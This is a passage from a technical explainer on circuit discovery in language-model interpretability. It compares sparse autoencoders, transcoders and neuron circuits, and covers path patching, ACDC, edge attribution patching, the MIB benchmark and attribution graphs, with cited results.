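After choosing the output and the comparison, the analyst has to decide what each node in the trace will represent. A node can be a whole attention head or MLP, a single neuron, or a feature learned by a second network. Finer units are easier to describe individually, but there are far more of them, and learned features only approximate the model.

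| Unit | What a node is | What it costs | What the trace loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or MLP | A whole component of the model | Nothing beyond running the model | Detail: each node does many unrelated jobs |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP | No training, but hundreds of thousands of candidates per token | Possibly clear meanings, since many neurons respond to several things |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | A learned direction in the activations at one place | Training at every place the analyst wants to read | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and the MLP's own computation |
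| Per-layer transcoder feature | A learned stand-in for part of one MLP | Training for every layer | Reconstruction error, plus long chains of near-duplicate features |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | A learned stand-in that also writes to later MLPs | Training with many more output weights | Reconstruction error, plus the order in which the layers did the work |

Early circuit work, including the IOI circuit, used the coarsest units, whole attention heads and MLPs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so a researcher can patch each one in turn. But a head or an MLP plays many unrelated roles across different texts, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. "Name mover" describes what a head does on IOI sentences and may not help explain what it does on computer code. Whole MLPs are worse, because a trace can show that the layer 20 MLP raised the logit of "Austin" but not how. The finer options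 mostly split up the MLPs and usually leave heads whole, although researchers have also trained sparse replacements for attention.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on a language model's activations. It rewrites an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one layer, as a sum of a few vectors from a much longer list:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

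x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Here f holds the activation of every feature, g is a nonlinear function that sets most of them to zero, and each column of W_dec is the vector that one feature contributes. The two b terms are learned constants. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising active features. Researchers hope that, if the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, each column of W_dec will match one concept.

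The reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors can matter a lot. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually left a model predicting text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for an SAE at one layer, and a circuit needs SAEs at several. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, but that it is hard to convert the effect into computing power well.

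The training objective also causes feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for cars, while a larger one has separate features for sports cars, taxis and car parts. The researcher chooses the SAE's size, so there is no special reason to treat either set of features as the model's own. In a trace, splitting spreads one step over many nodes that each have a small effect. To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues merge similar features by hand into "supernodes" and leave readers to judge whether the groupings make sense.

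Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation at the token "short" contains one direction for "starts with S" and another for the word's meaning. An SAE could represent it with two active features, or it could learn a single "short" feature whose vector already includes the S direction. The second option gives the same reconstruction with half as many active features, so the sparsity penalty pushes training towards it. The "starts with S" feature then responds to most words beginning with S but not to "short", and a trace of a spelling task would show a gap there even if the model handled "short" like any other word. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes polysemanticity in learned features to splitting and absorption, although researchers built SAEs to solve that problem.

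Features that look sensible are also weak evidence by themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that SAEs, like probes and several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

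### Transcoders

SAE features are awkward to connect into a circuit. An MLP sits between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next, and its nonlinearity makes the effect of the first on the second hard to state as a single number. A transcoder avoids this problem. It has the same form as an SAE, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features replace the MLP's computation. If the analyst also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors, the influence of one feature on the input to another becomes linear.

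A per-layer transcoder writes only to the output of its own MLP. In the cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues designed, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x_ℓ for the stream at layer ℓ, the encoder computes the feature activations

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature then has a separate output vector for every layer it writes to. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all features at that layer or earlier:

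ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

For layer 3, for example, this is W_dec,1→3 a₁ + W_dec,2→3 a₂ + W_dec,3→3 a₃. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · a_i)

In the penalty, i runs over the features of a layer, W_dec,i joins all of a feature's output vectors end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The norm prevents training from lowering the penalty by pairing a tiny activation with huge output vectors. The tanh function flattens out near 1. If the product inside it is 1, the feature adds 0.76 to the sum; at 3 it adds 0.995, and at 6 it adds almost exactly 1. Making a strong feature stronger therefore barely raises the penalty, while each extra active feature can add as much as λ, so the penalty comes close to counting active features.

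The extra output vectors are the main added expense. Ameisen and colleagues worked with an 18-layer research model that has MLPs in 17 of its layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it needs 153 decoder matrices (17 + 16 + … + 1), compared with 17 for a set of per-layer transcoders. They describe the up-front cost as significant but worth paying, because one trained transcoder serves for any number of traces. They trained versions from 300,000 features upwards, both for this model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their largest runs came out as follows:

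| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Ameisen and colleagues also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its MLPs. Its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%. Even so, 50% is low for a replacement meant to show how the original works. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones, so the transcoder receives activations unlike those in its training data. When the researchers trace a particular prompt, they add the difference between the transcoder's output and the MLPs' output back in as error nodes.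 This makes the final logits match exactly, but the error nodes are themselves unexplained.

Cross-layer features make shorter and more complete graphs than per-layer ones, partly because they remove repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, Copenhagen features appear only in layer 1 and write directly to later layers. This graph is easier to read, and one missing feature can no longer break the chain, but it may misrepresent the model. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits it, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their trace unfaithful to the mechanism.

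### Circuits built from neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them as components requires no extra training and introduces no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits can be about as small as SAE circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with more than 450,000 neurons. They were testing the usual objection to neurons, which is that a circuit would need too many of them because the model spreads each concept over a large number.

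Their main task was subject-verb agreement. The model reads "The parents" and should continue with "are" rather than "is". In harder phrases, such as "The secretaries near the cars", a second noun comes between the subject and the verb. The researchers used four sentence patterns, each with 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 more for testing it. They ranked all the nodes by attribution score, kept the top ones, and mean-ablated the rest. If a circuit is perfect, ablating the rest of the model preserves the full logit difference between the two verb forms, and ablating the circuit removes it entirely.

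Arora and colleagues made two changes, the first of which was to the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons had treated each entry of the MLP's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the down-projection, the matrix that returns them to the size of the residual stream. Circuits made from these were about 100 times smaller. The researchers attribute this to the MLP's nonlinear function, which acts on each internal activation separately and so encourages meanings to line up with single neurons during training. The down-projection then mixes the activations, so the same pressure does not apply to single entries of the output.

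The other change was the attribution method. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, and here it took ten backward passes through the network. RelP, the replacement, needs one. It freezes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their values for the prompt, and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals together, so that attribution is neither gained nor lost from layer to layer. A neuron's score is then

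score = (change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts) × (gradient of the logit difference)

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Neurons also did well when the researchers found the circuit without the second sentence of each pair, which matters for behaviours that have no obvious matching prompt. But even starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is far too many for a person to read.

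Their second task was to answer a question that combines two facts, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic's researchers had traced a similar question in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer features. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the neuron method identified 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 of them with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that the Anthropic team had found, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant usually had the expected effect. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capitals of other states. Only scaling the "state" group left the top answer unchanged. In most of the 50 questions they tried, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state.

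The interventions are better evidence than the matching groups, because the researchers already knew which six groups to look for when they picked 23 neurons out of 257. They also chose the strength of each group's intervention from a range. They say a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too big for a person to interpret without clustering the neurons.

Anthropic's own comparison favours learned features. As a baseline, Ameisen and colleagues used the model's neurons, setting every neuron below a chosen activation to zero. Cross-layer transcoders beat per-layer ones on every measure, and both did substantially better than the neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the Anthropic team did not report the obvious test, which is to keep the tracing method the same and replace the transcoder features with neurons. All the error in the neuron baseline comes from the neurons that the threshold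 removes. Ameisen and colleagues used a threshold because strong activations are easier to interpret. For the graph comparisons, they set it roughly where neurons scored as well on automated interpretability as the features in their smallest transcoders. The two findings can both be correct, because Ameisen and colleagues asked how much of the model is preserved at a given level of interpretability, while Arora and colleagues asked how many units a task needs, however interpretable those units are. Arora and colleagues also used SAEs that were only eight times as wide as the layers they read, and made no numerical comparison with cross-layer transcoders.

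### The argument that superposition was a misdiagnosis

A small circuit is of little use if its nodes are uninterpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons can be understood. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the polysemantic neurons that turned the field away from neurons. He calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

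Part of Cammarata's case concerns InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Chris Olah found some of the best-known examples. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. In another example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to use. Cammarata says that no later layer uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

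Cammarata also retrained the network with modern architectural improvements but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, he found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that a network short of neurons will use the same neurons for unrelated things.

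For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. In most current models a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he calls these two directions its poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. He explains most of the apparent mixtures as one job that expanded to related inputs during training. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together.

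Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, which depends on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what the auditor treats as a single concept. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these as one concept or several. Cammarata included a number because early readers felt lost without one.

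The same news report gives three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and considered the essay's picture of the field unrealistic. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update on the field as a whole. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's point holds even if Cammarata is right about neurons, since knowing what a part responds to is much less than knowing what the model does with it.

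Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a different reason to think that polysemantic neurons matter less than they seem to. They looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the Gospel writer. These inputs look like an arbitrary mixture, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Looking at what a neuron adds is the more useful test for a trace that ends at a logit. It also exposes a weakness in existing labels. The automated description of this neuron, from the same 2024 project whose descriptions Arora and colleagues used, doesn't mention "John".

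Superposition could also be real but absent from the MLP neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This view rests partly on work with toy models. If it is right, an analyst would still need learned features to interpret the residual stream at a given layer, but could trace the MLPs through their neurons.

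### How well descriptions predict neurons, and how many a token needs

Cammarata and four colleagues followed the essay with measurements, in Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few out of many small MLPs. For each neuron they traced what drove its activation and what used its output on different texts, and grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that dominated, although some were genuinely polysemantic. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

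- Detection: a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the predictions repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that was repairable.
- Synthesis: a model wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

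Detection is the easiest test to pass. One of the neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado would still separate most of the passages that activate it from random text. Simulation is more demanding because it checks whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

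testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results depend on. The author of this reply wants to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreak prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, because explaining surprising behaviour was an original purpose of the field. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on exactly the inputs that someone would most want to trace.

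The sparsity result came from one model, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. With the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But because larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token went up in every family of ordinary, non-expert models:

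| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The reply also shows that Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, out of the ablation. With that expert's neurons included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%, though ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

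These counts favor learned features less than they seem to, because the two figures differ in accuracy. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only 235 active features per token, but it has a reconstruction error of 21.7% before any of its features reach the logits, whereas the neuron counts allow the model's loss to rise by 2.9%. A trace also doesn't need every neuron that supports general prediction. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for the choice between "is" and "are", because taking the logit difference cancels most of the other neurons' effects and mean ablation preserves their average contribution.

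## Finding a circuit for a whole task

After choosing the nodes, an analyst can trace a single prompt or look for one circuit that performs a task across many prompts. To find a task circuit, the analyst writes prompts that all pose the same problem, picks a metric such as the logit difference, and removes as much of the model as possible without changing the result. The analyst usually removes a connection by patching in its value from a corrupted prompt.

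### The indirect-object circuit

The founding example is the IOI circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* by working backwards from the logits of GPT-2 small. They generated sentences from 15 templates with slots for names, a place and an object, and filled the slots with single-token words so that positions would line up. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Each sentence had a comparison version with three unrelated names, none repeated.

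Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, so it can't tell whether the head acts on the logits directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the comparison sentence, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the comparison sentence and every other head frozen at its original value. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
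3. Run the original sentence a last time with that recorded input in place, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them. What remains is the direct connection, including any MLPs along the way.

Wang and colleagues first took the final residual stream as the receiver. Patching three late heads, the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching two other heads, the negative name movers, raised the logit difference. These heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whatever they attend to.

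The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which help determine where they attend. Four heads had a large effect, and Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject, "John". These heads send two signals, one for the name itself and one for the position where it first occurred. By patching in sentences that altered one signal at a time, the researchers fitted a simple formula:

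logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

Each signal is 1 originally and −1 when inverted, and the name signal is 0 for an unrelated name. With both signals inverted, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The position signal has more than twice the effect of the name signal.

Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values led back to heads that detect the repetition. In the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk ...", the groups work in this order:

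| Group | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "and", after the first "John" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Second "John" | Use the previous-token heads' record to attend to "and", and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
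| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it, though later work disputes such scores. More persuasively, the circuit helped them find inputs that the model gets wrong. If the model avoids "John" because that name is repeated, then repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

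The circuit describes only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role for later work.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

In path patching by hand, a researcher has to decide which receiver to examine next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph in which every head and MLP can read from every earlier one. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges, counting a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The algorithm goes like this:

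1. Start with the full graph, set a threshold, and order the nodes from output to input.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far this raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the rise is below the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

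Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050. If cutting an edge raises the divergence to 0.054, the edge stays cut because the increase is below the threshold, and the next test starts from 0.054. Each decision therefore depends on earlier ones, and in one experiment the order of testing changed the result.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which people had already found by hand. But its success depends heavily on the metric it uses. Conmy and colleagues scored its results against circuits found by hand, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, it scored 0.869 with KL divergence but 0.589 with the logit difference. On greater-than, switching from KL divergence to the task's own metric lowered the score from 0.853 to 0.461.

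The logit difference is a good metric for measuring the effect of one patch, but a search that tries to keep it high can wrongly remove parts of the circuit. Cutting a negative name mover's edge raises the logit difference, so the search favors cutting it. ACDC never recovered the negative heads with this metric, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Edge attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

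ACDC needs a forward pass for every test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effect of each patch from gradients instead. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). If e is the vector that an edge carries and L is the metric, then:

score(e) = (e_corrupted − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e_clean

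This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it treats L as linear near the clean run. For example, if corruption changes the vector by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated change in L is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

EAP takes little compute because all edges share the same three passes through the model. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the corrupted vectors, one on the clean prompt gives all the clean vectors, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Scoring each edge then takes only a dot product. The analyst ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

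EAP's circuits matched human-found circuits more closely than ACDC's did on two of three tasks, which is surprising because EAP's estimates are poor. On a task about completing a Python function's documentation, they correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Human-found circuits are also an unreliable standard, since they may include edges that don't matter and omit some that do. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

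### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

EAP fails where the gradient is zero. It can't use KL divergence from the clean run as its metric, because at the clean prompt the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its slope is zero too. Other metrics can also be flat at the clean prompt. Suppose an edge carries an activation of 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Corrupting the activation lowers the metric by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance.

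Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and averages the gradient over them. For an edge from u to v:

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u)ᵀ × (1/m) Σ_k ∂L/∂z_v, evaluated at the input z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

Here z is clean, z′ is corrupted, and k runs from 1 to m. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the blend, five steps evaluate the slope at activations of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slopes are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so the estimated fall is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. More steps would bring the estimate closer to the true value of 1.

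Hanna and colleagues judged the methods by faithfulness instead of overlap with manually found circuits. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the task depends on. On naming the country for a capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every circuit size. On IOI with the logit difference, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching soon passed 0.8.

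### What each search costs

These are the approximate amounts of compute needed to score GPT-2 small's edges on one batch of prompts. The ACDC figures come from *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which ran ACDC on ten behaviours.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,000 | None |
| ACDC | 3,400 to 20,000 | None |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | 6 | 5 |

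ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, which is roughly proportional to the square of the number of nodes. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they call it exponential in the number of nodes. ACDC can need fewer passes than there are edges, because once a component no longer reaches the output, ACDC doesn't need to test the edges that feed it.

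### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on fixed prompts and models. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a set called ARC. For a circuit C, with m(·) for the average logit difference and ∅ for a model with everything ablated:

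faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

They measure this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot it as a curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does on the task, including what works against the right answer, while CPR rewards finding the parts that help.

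| Method (CMD, lower is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

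EAP-IG did best on average across both metrics. Exact patching did badly on Qwen even though it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Circuits made of whole nodes also scored poorly, since keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges.

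A low CMD is weak evidence that a method finds good small circuits. CMD is an area measured over the share of edges kept, so circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer account for only 1% of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 1% and everything from 2% upwards would score about 0.015, as good as the best results in the table. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, far more than a person can interpret one by one.

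Three teams entered this part of the benchmark in a shared task later in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team averaged the scores of four methods, which raised the CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, which gave strong CMD scores on most tasks but a poor 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama. Arora and colleagues tried RelP, their one-pass substitute for integrated gradients, in the benchmark's methods and found that it also works well for edges between whole components.

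A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' logit difference, averaged over all circuit sizes, was more than twice the full model's. A circuit can exceed the full model's logit difference by leaving out components that lower it, like the negative name movers. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it describes the model poorly.

In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reported first place on the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6. A month later, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared that method's released circuits with those from its own search, which accounts for interactions between components. Over twelve combinations of model and task, the new search's CMD averaged about 0.24, against 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution had a higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. The comparison used circuits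 of whole components, while the leaderboard entry scored edges, so the figures don't apply directly to that entry. They do show that a method can lead on one of the benchmark's metrics and do badly on the other.

### One pruning policy for twelve behaviours

All these searches start from scratch for each task. In May 2026, Khadka instead used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, to teach a single policy to prune GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first narrows the graph to the 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step, the policy receives the remaining edges and the circuit's current faithfulness, then removes up to 30 edges, removes all of one component's outgoing edges, or stops. The reward favours small circuits and heavily penalises any that fall below a faithfulness target.

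The twelve training behaviours cover only three tasks, with four variants each of IOI, greater-than and Python documentation. The seven behaviours that Khadka held out for testing are a better test of generality. After brief further training on each one, the policy's circuits had faithfulness scores from 0.89 to 0.995. Even before this further training, its circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier studies had named, including 11 of 12 for subject-verb agreement.

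The policy's circuits were also at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges on nine of ten behaviours, so it does more than repeat the ranking it starts from. But it doesn't beat a separate search for each task. This table gives the number of edges each method needed for a faithfulness of 0.9, with forward passes in brackets:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy selection | MechRL |
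|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 (6,590) | 700 | 440 (2,539) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (7,682) | Not reached with 3,000 | 290 (2,446) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (9,599) | 2,000 | 700 (2,551) |

The MechRL counts omit training, which took about 600,000 passes. Over Khadka's ten behaviours, the policy used about 5,800 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC on average, so it would take about 100 behaviours to save as many passes as training used. The further training on a new behaviour takes another 40,000 passes, more than ACDC's entire search, and the last three rows of the table depend on it. Khadka claims no reduction in total computing and presents the result as evidence that a pruning procedure can transfer between tasks. Larger models would be harder still, because the policy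 can't yet handle even GPT-2 small's full set of edges.

### What a task circuit buys and costs

The main benefit of a task circuit is that it covers many prompts. The IOI circuit describes how GPT-2 small handles a family of sentences, and it helped researchers find an error the model makes on sentences outside that family. A trace of one prompt can't show by itself that the model uses the same steps on other prompts.

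This generality depends on someone constructing carefully matched clean and corrupted prompts. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) rates circuit discovery as strong causal evidence, but says its key limitation is sensitivity to the set-up and the contrasting inputs. The software library *CircuitKIT* (2026) can run several algorithms on the same task. Doing so can expose errors in a search, but not a bad choice of clean and corrupted prompts, because all the algorithms use the same ones.

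Most of these searches also return coarse nodes, either heads or whole MLPs. Someone still has to work out what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did with separate experiments for each group of heads.

Finally, a circuit can include skills unrelated to the task. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 small continues with "question". Induction explains part of this prediction, because "a question" appears earlier in the prompt. But the last token alone also makes some continuations more likely, as "Francis" does with "Bacon", and other skills respond to the rest of the text. A search that preserves the output keeps the components for all these skills.

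To isolate the paths for one skill, Chen and colleagues find circuits for each text and for two altered versions of it. The first version is meant to preserve only the other skills, and the second only the effect of the last token. They keep the paths that appear in the original text's circuit but in neither altered version's circuit. Removing these paths changed the model's answer on almost every sample, while removing about 500 random paths had much less effect. However, the kept paths can't reproduce the model's output on their own, so the usual test of faithfulness doesn't apply to them.

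## Tracing a single prompt with an attribution graph

An attribution graph explains one prediction on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the features that were active and the candidate next tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The analyst doesn't need a dataset of matched sentences or a corrupted version of the prompt, but learns only how the model processed that prompt.

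Ameisen and colleagues developed the method by extending earlier work by Dunefsky and others. It has five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder.
2. Correct this replacement so that it matches the original model exactly on the prompt.
3. Calculate the direct effect of every node on every later node.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the prediction.
5. Label and group the nodes that remain, then test the account by changing features in the original model.

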